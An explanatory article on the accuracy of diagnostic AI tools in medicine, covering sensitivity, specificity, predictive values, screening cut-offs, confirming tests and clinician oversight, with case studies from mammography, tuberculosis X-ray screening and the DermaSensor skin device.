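# Human oversight of diagnostic AI in screening, teaching and research

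## What a diagnostic AI reports, and what limited specificity means

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a brain recording or a written case history, to report which disease the patient may have. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

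Many of these tools detect most cases of disease but also flag many healthy people. Researchers who test such a tool often conclude that it should not diagnose anyone by itself. They suggest using it for initial screening, teaching or generating hypotheses, provided a human checks the output. How much that check must achieve depends on what the tool reports, how often it misses disease or flags healthy people, and what happens after an error.

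### The main kinds of tool

Most of the cleared devices analyze images. In colonoscopy, where a physician examines the large bowel with a camera, computer-aided detection software marks a possible polyp on the screen, and computer-aided diagnosis software predicts the polyp's tissue type. The mark or label is usually based on a score. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone-marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell, the type that doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The screen will typically show only "plasma cell", as it would if the model had rated it 99% likely.

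Triage software uses a score to sort a worklist so that urgent cases reach a radiologist sooner. The doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* used a tool that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal before the radiologist's report arrived. They liked it for clearly normal films because they could send those patients home faster. Some preferred to wait for the report when the tool marked a film as abnormal, because it flagged too many films that way. Much of the time the tool might have saved was therefore lost.

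With autonomous AI, a clinic acts on the result without a clinician reading the case first. The usual example is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. One such system detects the disease in about 87% of people who have it and correctly clears about 91% of those who don't, according to Fullscript, a company blog and therefore a weak source.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text. Given a case history, it can write a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms. Multimodal LLMs also accept images. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, reanalyzed ten-item lists that three LLMs from 2023 had written for 392 published cases. Physicians had judged 823 entries correct and 10,875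 incorrect. Most of the incorrect entries are expected, since each case has one final diagnosis and each list has ten places. But there were 1,176 lists and only 823 correct entries, so at least 30% of the lists had no correct entry. The team then used another LLM to score how predictable each entry was from the case text. Correct entries tended to score better, but the method could not reliably rank the right diagnosis above the strongest wrong one, so a physician still has to do that sorting.

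### Sensitivity, specificity and the cut-off

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag. A tool with a specificity of 80% therefore flags 20% of people without the disease, and this share is its false-positive rate.

Where a tool produces a score, sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off, the score above which the tool flags a case. Lowering the cut-off flags more people, both sick and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Tools can also differ widely in their balance of sensitivity and specificity without anyone having chosen it. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* compared two older general-purpose LLMs on magnified images of skin cancers and moles. ChatGPT-4o had a sensitivity of 96.5%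 and a specificity of 53.7%; Gemini 2.0 Flash had 56.4% and 98.8%. The figures for a single model can also vary with the type of image. On ordinary photographs, ChatGPT-4o's specificity was higher, at 79.4%, and its sensitivity lower, at 90.6%.

A high sensitivity means little without the specificity, because a tool that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. GPT-4o came close to this in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, where it caught 96.8% of melanomas but also flagged 81.6% of the images without melanoma. Purpose-built software can also overcall. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, such software was more sensitive but less specific than two radiologists in their first year of practice.

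Both figures also depend on who decided which people had the disease. Gitau points out that trained specialists disagree about borderline plasma cells often enough to change some diagnoses, and that labels set by majority vote don't show this disagreement. Specificity measured against such labels partly measures agreement with one group of experts.

### Predictive values, and why prevalence matters

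A patient with a positive result wants to know something that neither sensitivity nor specificity answers: how likely is the disease, given the flag? That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it. Both depend on the prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

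PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line counts the true alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms, true and false.

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and screens 10,000 people for a disease with a prevalence of 1%. It flags 95 of the 100 people with the disease and misses 5. It also flags 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 people without the disease. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the disease.

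| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 100 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,600 |
| Correctly unflagged | 7,920 | 6,400 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.6% | 54.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 98.5% |

At a prevalence of 1%, about 21 of every 22 flagged people are healthy. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV only to 4.8%. For half of the flagged people to have the disease, the specificity would have to reach about 99%. The NPV of 99.9% is high, but it should be compared with the 99% accuracy of declaring everyone healthy without a test.

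In the specialist clinic, slightly more than half of the same tool's alarms are correct. The tool also misses 100 people instead of 5, so a negative result is less reliable there.

Sensitivity and specificity may change with the patients being tested, although the calculation assumes they don't. People in a specialist clinic who don't have the disease often have something that resembles it, so a tool is more likely to wrongly flag them than healthy volunteers. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, a review of AI for rare diseases in children, recommends that tests at new sites keep the real prevalence of the disease and include patients with common conditions that resemble it.

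In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the researchers selected cases so that half had a stroke, and GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 16.4%. They warn against applying their predictive values to an emergency department, where strokes are rarer and the same false-positive rate would yield a lower positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct).

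### Why screening, teaching and hypotheses

The 1% column supports using the tool for screening. The tool clears 7,925 people, including 5 missed cases, and flags 2,075 for a confirming test, which is a second, more specific examination. A false alarm leads to an unneeded test, which may be anything from a repeat photograph to a biopsy. A missed case can deprive the patient of early treatment, and because nobody follows up a negative result, the error may stay hidden for a long time. Developers of screening tools therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

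*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* tested a model that looks for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in recordings of children's brain activity. The model had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 53.4%, measured per short segment of recording, not per child. The researchers rule out autonomous diagnosis and propose the model as a cheap first filter in schools or primary care, though they concede that false positives could cause unnecessary referrals. Because it flags nearly half of the segments from unaffected children, the model would be a weak filter unless combining each child's segments improves the figures, which the researchers say still needs testing.

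Teaching looks safer because no patient's treatment depends directly on the answer and a supervisor can correct it. But a classroom has no confirming test to catch errors, and a student who learns something wrong can later harm patients. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek*, which tested the two LLMs on a Chinese examination for senior ultrasound specialists, recommends them for explanations and self-testing under supervision but not for unsupervised diagnosis. The models did substantially worse on questions with images. *Performance of multimodal large language models* is more sceptical. It found that LLMs confidently gave wrong answers to a substantial minority of image questions in anatomy, pathology and radiology, and concluded that they are not yet fit to serve as authoritative teaching resources.

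"Hypothesis generation" covers two activities. In one, an LLM suggests conditions that the physician may not have considered for a single patient. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that its diagnostic agent was well suited to suggesting rare diseases, while expert physicians were still better at deciding which high-stakes possibility to put first. If a physician makes the decision, a wrong suggestion leads to some extra thought or an extra test.

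There is also evidence against this use. Euronews (2026) reported that LLMs failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time when researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested them on the early stage of a consultation, with little information available. A member of the team told Medical Economics that the models did well on the final diagnosis and were weakest at listing the possibilities. The proposal would therefore use LLMs at the step where they did worst in this study. The two findings can both be true, since a poor list may still add one rare disease to a physician's better list. But they give little support to starting from the model's list.

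The other activity is research, where flagged cases may suggest a pattern to study or supply the patients for a study. An error can waste the study or, worse, produce a misleading result. If a team counted every flagged patient in the 20% column as a case, 46% of its cases would not have the disease, and any true difference between patients and healthy controls would look much smaller than it is.

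### The recommendation for two named tools

The advice to limit such tools to screening, teaching and generating hypotheses combines recommendations from different sources, and papers on particular technologies tend to recommend only one or two of these uses. *Video and Wearable Sensor Technologies for Early Detection of Cerebral Palsy*, for instance, describes digital movement assessment as useful for screening, training and improving referrals, but not for confirming a diagnosis. Two papers on versions of ChatGPT show the kind of performance on which the advice is based.

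*Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT Model 5.1 in the Optical Characterization* (Osorio-Euan, Lopez Garcia and Escandon Espinoza, 2026) tested the model on 93 lesions that physicians had found during colonoscopy at a Mexican hospital. The model had to distinguish adenomas, which can turn into cancer, from other lesions. Laboratory examination of the removed tissue provided the correct diagnoses. The model recognised 34 of 35 adenomas and wrongly called 12 of the 58 other lesions adenomas, giving a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 79.3%. Those figures are very close to those of the tool in the worked example, but the PPV was 73.9% because the prevalence of adenomas was 37.6%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same model would have a PPV of about 4.5%.

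On this basis, Osorio-Euan and colleagues recommend ChatGPT 5.1 as an aid during colonoscopy, with tissue examination still required. The evidence is thin, because one more missed adenoma would have lowered the sensitivity to 94.3%. The paper is also inconsistent about what the model received. The methods section describes images together with written descriptions, while the list of limitations refers to descriptions rather than direct image analysis. If the model relied mainly on the descriptions, the study partly measured the skill of the physicians who wrote them.

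In Singapore, Phua and Tan (2025), in *Flexing ChatGPT-4o's Diagnostic Muscle*, tested an earlier model on 200 sets of elbow X-rays from children, half of them with a fracture. It recognised 87 of the 100 fractures and 82 of the 100 normal elbows. In most false alarms, the model mistook a growth plate, a normal feature of a child's bone, for a fracture. Phua and Tan suggest using it for triage and as a second opinion in hospitals without a children's radiologist, and call human oversight essential. Their PPV of 83% again reflects the make-up of the test set; if one child in ten had a fracture, it would be about 35%. The researchers also had the model circle the fractures, which would have made oversight easier, but every circle was in the wrong place, even though the model's text often named the right site.

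Another team got very different results from the same model. In *Artificial intelligence meets pediatric orthopedics*, ChatGPT-4o had a sensitivity of 19.3% and a specificity of 36% for fractures just above the elbow, the most common kind in the Singapore set. Differences in images and prompts may explain part of the gap, but a hospital could hardly have known in advance which result it would get.

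### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct, override or stop an AI tool. Recommendations often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person does.

A person may approve each result before it takes effect. Gitau proposes that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation, and document this, before it enters the medical record. Such approval verifies the result only if the clinician checks it against other evidence, such as the image itself. It is also laborious, requiring 10,000 checks in the 1% example. Checking only the flagged cases reduces the number to 2,075, but then nobody looks at the 5 cases the tool missed. And because most outputs are correct, clinicians may come to rely on them too much (automation bias) and approve them as a formality.

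Alternatively, a person may supervise a running system and step in when something looks wrong. For example, a tool can abstain and pass a case to an expert when its confidence falls below a set level. But neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, and those cases never reach the expert. Supervision can extend to the clinicians. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would track how often radiologists agree with a tool. If one of them accepts 99 results in 100 from software that is 95% accurate, someone should talk to that radiologist.

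In an audit, a person reviews past results for patterns of error. This usually comes too late to help the patients concerned, but it can protect later ones. At low prevalence, a random sample reveals very little about missed disease. In the 1% example, an auditor would have to re-examine about 1,600 unflagged people to expect to find one missed case. Auditors can work more efficiently by starting with patients who later turned out to have the disease and checking what the tool had reported about them.

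## Choosing the cut-off and the confirming test in screening

In the example of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, a screening programme can reduce the 1,980 false alarms by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more disease. It can also give flagged people a confirming test before anyone treats them. The cut-off determines how many of these tests the programme must provide, so it makes sense to choose the two together.

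### What a lower cut-off costs

A large American study of breast screening measured the trade-off. Hannah Milch, Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a commercial program called Transpara on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 2010 to 2019 that radiologists had already read without the software. They then used a state cancer registry to see which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025).

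Transpara sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. At the higher cut-off, only the elevated group counted as positive; the lower cut-off also included the intermediate group. The percentages below come from AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* and cover 26,693 standard digital mammograms. The recall rate is the share of examinations after which a woman would be called back for more tests. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published figures.

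| | Radiologists | AI, higher cut-off | AI, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Cancers found, of about 150 | 133 | 112 | 141 |
| False alarms | 1,780 | 3,625 | 10,990 |

At the higher cut-off, the software raised about 32 false alarms for each cancer it found. Moving to the lower cut-off added the intermediate group, where the software found about 29 more cancers. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 7,365 false alarms in that group, or about 250 for each extra cancer. Anyone choosing a cut-off should look at the ratio for the added group, because the average over all flagged women is much lower and hides it.

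The negative predictive value is no help here: it hardly moved, and declaring every woman healthy would have scored 99.4%.

A better cut-off could not have made the software equal to the radiologists either. At the higher cut-off, it found fewer cancers than they did and recalled twice as many women. Milch's team suggests that one reason is that the software couldn't compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. The comparison also favours the radiologists somewhat, because their recalls determined which women had further tests. If the software flagged a cancer that the radiologists had missed, it counted as a false alarm unless the cancer was diagnosed within the year. The study covered one centre and one software version.

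There is a simple rule for deciding whether a group of people is worth flagging. Let *p* be the share of the group with the disease, *B* the benefit of finding one case and *H* the harm of one false alarm. Flagging the group does more good than harm if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

In Transpara's intermediate group, *p* was about 0.4%, so recalling all of these women is justified only if finding one cancer outweighs about 250 false recalls. People will disagree about whether it does, but the figure makes their disagreement specific. *H* also depends on what the confirming test involves.

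A programme can also set a very high cut-off for a limited purpose. In May 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reported that Diana Miglioretti's team at the University of California, Davis, had tested two AI tools that flagged 2% of mammograms and caught half of the screen-detected cancers. The team proposes same-day further tests for the women whose mammograms are flagged. A sensitivity of 50% is acceptable for this purpose if radiologists still read all the other mammograms.

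All these figures, including the large number of recalls, describe software working alone. When radiologists at one American centre began using a slightly later version of Transpara but still made the decisions themselves, neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate changed significantly, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

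### Two tests in series

When a programme adds a confirming test, a person counts as positive only if both results are positive. This is called testing in series. If the two tests make their errors independently of each other:

combined sensitivity = sensitivity of tool × sensitivity of confirming test

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of tool) × (1 − specificity of confirming test)

Sensitivity falls because a sick person must now test positive twice. Specificity rises because a healthy person has to be unlucky twice.

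Suppose the confirming test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 2,075 flagged people in the example, it is positive on average for 85.5 of the 95 with the disease and 99 of the 1,980 without it. Together, the tool and the confirming test have a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 99%. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the programme dropped the tool and gave everyone the confirming test.

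| | Tool alone | Tool, then confirming test | Confirming test for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming tests | 0 | 2,075 | 10,000 |
| True positives | 95 | 85.5 | 90 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 99 | 495 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.6% | 46.3% | 15.4% |

A positive confirming test raises the positive predictive value tenfold, to 46%, which is why the confirming test is the main safeguard in screening with a tool of low specificity. More than half of the people with two positive results are still healthy, so a doctor would want more evidence before starting a risky treatment.

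The safeguard also rules out some real cases. The two tests together miss 14.5 cases, including 9.5 that the tool correctly flagged but the confirming test rejected. A programme that lowers its cut-off to catch a few more cases can easily lose them at the confirming test.

### When both tests err on the same people

The formulas fail if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a healthy person may have an old scar that looks like disease. If the scar causes a false positive in both the software and the confirming test, the second test does not protect this person.

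In the example, the confirming test would be wrong about 5% of all healthy people, or 495 of 9,900. If its errors are independent of the tool's, the tool flags only 99 of those 495. In the worst case it flags all 495, and the positive predictive value drops from 46% to about 15%. The screening step would then avoid 7,925 confirming tests but would not remove any of the false positives that the confirming test would have produced by itself. In a milder case, where the confirming test is wrong about 15% of the flagged healthy people instead of 5%, 297 false positives remain and the predictive value is about 22%. The relevant figure is therefore the confirming test's specificity *among people whom the tool has flagged*, because a specificity measured in the general population may be too high.

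Shared errors among sick people have the opposite effect. If the confirming test tends to miss the same difficult cases as the tool, it wrongly clears fewer of the people the tool flagged, and true positives can rise from 85.5 to as many as 90. The 5 people the tool missed stay missed either way.

A good confirming test relies on evidence the tool did not use. A scar that causes the tool to misread an X-ray may well mislead a doctor who looks at the same image, but it is much less likely to affect a laboratory test for a bacterium.

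### Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

In screening for tuberculosis (TB), software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and people who score above the cut-off have a laboratory test, usually on sputum. The second test is needed because chest X-rays have low specificity, especially where HIV and past TB are common (Scott, 2025, *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*).

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) recommended the software as an option for replacing the human reader in screening people aged 15 and over, and in triage, which means sorting patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. A later guideline kept it (WHO, 2025). In June 2025, WHO also approved six products for screening (WHO, 2025).

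The original evidence came from three products. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the evaluators set each product to a sensitivity of 90% and compared its specificity with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies. Results varied widely for both the software and the readers, and overlapped so much that WHO's expert group saw little difference between them. Matching the readers is a modest standard, since they were inconsistent, but many places with a lot of TB have no radiologist. The recommendation covers only TB of the lungs, and the group had no data on whether the software could detect other lung diseases.

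WHO leaves the choice of cut-off to the user and warns that screening and triage may need different ones. Typically, fewer than 5% of people in a screening programme have TB, compared with 10–20% in triage, and screening finds disease earlier, when scores may be lower. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, advises that no single cut-off works for all products, versions and uses, and that collecting local data is the best way to choose one.

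A cut-off may need to be reset when the software is updated. The Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary results for two versions of a product called CAD4TB, with the molecular test Xpert as the standard. At a cut-off of 50, version 6 had a sensitivity of 97% and saved 30% of the Xpert tests, while version 7 had a sensitivity of 90% and saved 52%. A clinic that installed the update and kept the same cut-off would have missed more than three times as many cases, without anyone having decided to accept this. Resetting the cut-off would have made the update an improvement, because when both versions saved 55% of the tests, version 7 found 88% of the cases and version 6 found 80%.

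### DermaSensor in primary care

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious spot on the skin and analyses the light that comes back. It displays "Monitor" for a negative result and "Investigate Further" for a positive one, with a score from 1 to 10. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. The FDA's decision summary (available as Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.*) states that the device is not a screening tool. The doctor must already suspect skin cancer, so the doctor's visual examination is the first test and the device is the second. A dermatologist then checks the finding, with a biopsy if necessary.

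In the main study, primary care doctors in the United States and Australia used DermaSensor on 1,579 suspicious spots and then biopsied every one. The biopsies found 224 skin cancers or high-risk moles. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%, compared with 83.0% and 54.2% for the doctors. It flagged 1,074 harmless spots and missed 10 of the 224 cancers or high-risk moles, including 5 of the 29 melanomas.

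The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than an unneeded referral, and because the doctor makes the final decision. It also compared the device and the doctors at the same sensitivity. To find 95.5% of the cancers, the doctors would have had to refer so many patients that their specificity would have been only 9.0%.

Much of the gap between the device and the doctors comes from the choice of cut-off. The summary lists the percentage of spots with each score that were dangerous, such as 6.4% for a score of 1 and 61.3% for a score of 10. If scores of 1 and 2 had counted as negative, the device's sensitivity would have been about 87% and its specificity about 50%, not far from the doctors' figures. The maker chose a lower cut-off to catch more cancers and accepted more false alarms as a result.

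The effect on patients depends on how doctors decide once they have seen the device's result. In a study where 108 doctors judged images of skin lesions, the device raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%. Among 1,000 suspicious spots like those in the main study, doctors would refer about 13 more cancers and about 100 more harmless spots. That is about eight extra harmless spots referred for each extra cancer, a far better rate than the 250 extra recalls in the mammography study. Two similar studies also found higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

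Negative results were less repeatable than positive ones. When doctors scanned the same spots again, positive results agreed about 95% of the time and negative results only 46%, according to the summary on Innolitics. A patient told "Monitor" might well have been told "Investigate Further" on a second scan.

Later publications report similar results. Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 32.5% in a melanoma study, and The Hospitalist reports 97.0% and 26.2% in a maker-funded study at four dermatology offices. DermaSensor (2026) claims that its device clears 21–33% of the harmless spots that doctors found suspicious enough to biopsy, but 61–77% of those that had worried only patients. These are the vendor's own figures, but the difference makes sense because harmless spots that fool a doctor look more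 like cancer.

### The harms of false alarms

A false alarm can mean days or weeks of worry, time off work, radiation from another scan, or a scar from a biopsy. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* describes an earlier skin device with a specificity of 10%, which was withdrawn after it led to unnecessary biopsies.

False alarms also harm people who have the disease, by making them wait longer for a confirming test. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people a month, with the same results as in the example, and can carry out 1,500 confirming tests a month. It flags 2,075 people, so the waiting list grows by 575 a month, and only about one in 22 people on it has the disease. Testing the people with the highest scores first would help, provided the scores predict disease well.

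Doctors may also order more tests than expected. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) studied whether AI would reduce the number of chest CT scans in emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a CT scan shows it more reliably than an X-ray. In an online survey, 231 doctors in Türkiye judged 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, before and after seeing the software's marks.

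After doctors saw the AI's marks, the share of their answers in favour of a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose from 9.0% to 40.6% for X-rays with a pneumothorax, and from 7.1% to 12.8% for those without one. Many of the added scans would have been useful. In subtle cases, doctors initially missed the pneumothorax 339 times, and in 211 of these they asked for a scan after seeing the marks.

The size of the increase is doubtful. The researchers counted a doctor as wanting a scan at the first step only if the answer was "not sure", so a doctor who recognised the pneumothorax and planned a scan anyway was counted as making a new request. About 30% of the answer pairs contradicted each other. Without those pairs, the share rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and the increase for X-rays without a pneumothorax disappeared. More importantly, the researchers used only X-rays on which the software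 was right, so the study did not measure how many scans false alarms would cause. With a tool of low specificity, these scans could easily outnumber the useful ones.

### Who should set the cut-off, and what must be ready first

Makers usually supply a cut-off, but the cancer rates they predict may not hold locally. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of Transpara, gives the maker's expected rates as 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the intermediate group and 167 in the elevated group. In the Milch study, the intermediate group also had about 4, but the elevated group had only about 30. The figures may refer to different versions or ways of counting. Still, a hospital that relied on the maker's figures would have expected cancer in one in six elevated-risk examinations and found it in about one in 33.

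The people who run the screening programme should make the final choice, together with the clinicians and laboratories that will do the confirming tests and with people who might be screened. The maker can report the sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off, but it can't decide how many biopsies are acceptable for each early diagnosis, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Where the cut-off is fixed, as in DermaSensor, a clinic can still decide what to do at each score, such as how quickly to refer a patient who scores 10.

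To choose a cut-off, a programme needs scores and confirming test results from its own population, measured with the software version it will use. Some people with scores below the proposed cut-off must also have the confirming test, or the programme won't know how many cases the cut-off misses. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted*, a toolkit from 2021, guides TB programmes through such a study. Finding enough cases is difficult. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 100 confirmed cases means testing about 10,000 people, and even then, if the measured sensitivity is 95%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Old X-rays of known patients are quicker to collect, but those patients often had more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

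A programme that can't wait for this can start with a cautious cut-off and adjust it in cycles as results come in, which the Stop TB Partnership lists among its strategies. The share of people flagged is known within days and shows whether the laboratory can cope. If it can't, raising the cut-off will reduce the number of tests, but the programme should state how many more cases it will miss. With version 6 of CAD4TB, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 saved another 12% of the laboratory tests and missed another 12% of the cases.

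More testing capacity is the better remedy where it is affordable. It may become cheaper for TB. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces recommendations for molecular tests that clinics can do near the patient, for tongue swabs, which are easier to collect than sputum, and for pooling several people's sputum to save money. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-ray Devices* has checklists for judging whether a site is ready to start.

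Someone must also make sure that flagged people take the confirming test. If 30% of them don't, the programme in the example finds about 60 of the 100 cases instead of 85.5. No plausible change to the cut-off would make up for that. Before screening starts, the programme therefore needs to set up a list to record flagged people, name a person to contact them, and set a time limit for each step.

People with a negative result need advice too. DermaSensor reports that 3.4% of the spots marked "Monitor" in its main study were malignant, so patients should know to return if a spot grows or changes. Someone with a lasting cough needs to see a doctor even after a negative TB screen, since the cause may be another lung disease. People whom the tool flagged but the confirming test cleared may warrant an earlier repeat test, because in the example about one in 200 of them has the disease, compared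 with one in 1,600 of those the tool never flagged.

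## How screening programmes divide the reading between software and clinicians

The cut-off determines which images the software flags, but screening programmes choose whether a flagged woman goes straight to further tests or a second radiologist just looks at her images. The best evidence on this choice comes from breast screening, where large studies have tested several ways of sharing the work.

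Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram. If a case is difficult or the two disagree, a consensus meeting of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes about twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

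Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. When radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20–30% of these cases. Software might find some of these cancers, but it might also miss cancers that a second radiologist would have found.

### AI as an aid to one reader

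In Korea and much of the United States, only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Software changes this routine very little. It marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides after looking at both the image and the marks. Nobody else can catch a cancer that the radiologist and the software both miss, or that the radiologist dismisses despite a correct mark. Experiments on reader behaviour show that the marks can also mislead the radiologist.

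*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-STREAM study in Korea's national programme found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The American centre whose radiologists began using Transpara saw no significant change in cancer detection or recalls, so a programme with single readers can't count on the gain seen in Korea.

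The largest study of AI support, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* by Elsner, Gomille and colleagues, comes from Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram. It covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, and radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. But the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software, and those who chose it may have been more experienced or had a different workload. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore give the study less weight than a much smaller randomised trial.

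### AI in place of the second reader

In one arrangement, a radiologist and the software read each mammogram separately. If either flags it, radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting, so they still decide on every recall. The programme misses any cancer that only a second radiologist would have noticed.

The ScreenTrustCAD study measured this loss at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a program made by Lunit read each woman's mammograms. The radiologists did not see the program's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram that the program scored above a set level went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study could therefore compare several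 combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. The table uses the results that AuntMinnie reported.

| Readers | Cancers found | Cancers missed, of 269 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 19 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 8 |
| AI alone | 246 | 23 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 0 |

The result in the last row is perfect by definition, because the study could count a cancer only if at least one of the three readers had flagged it. The table omits any cancers that all three missed.

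When software replaced the second radiologist, screening missed 8 cancers that only that radiologist had flagged but found 19 that only the software had flagged. On its own, the software was no better than the two radiologists together. It helped because its mistakes differed from theirs, and a good confirming test must likewise make different mistakes from the test it confirms.

In the row for AI alone, the software picked the mammograms for discussion, but radiologists in the consensus meeting decided whom to recall. Their decisions contributed to the fall in false positives in this row, from 1,382 to 768 per 100,000 women. A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women had cancer more often if the software had flagged their mammogram than if a radiologist had.

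How well the software substitutes for a human reader also depends on whether a woman has been screened before. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, compared an AI reader with the first human reader. Among women attending for the first time, the AI would have recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the radiologists, and it found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, it found the most cancers but also had the highest recall rate. One likely reason is that radiologists can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones. If so, first visits would be the safest place to start replacing a reader with software.

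### An AI score that decides between one reader and two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, used software to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

The trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. If the software could not produce a score, which happened for 0.8% of the women, the mammogram went to standard double reading.

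Radiologists in the trial always knew the software's score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the mammogram without the software's marks and then looked at the marks. They were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

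Knowing the risk score can bias a reader, and Lång and colleagues wanted to use this bias. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew that the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high. The approach is weakest when a cancer has a score of 9 or less, because a single radiologist reads the examination expecting it to be normal, and no colleague is there to correct a mistake.

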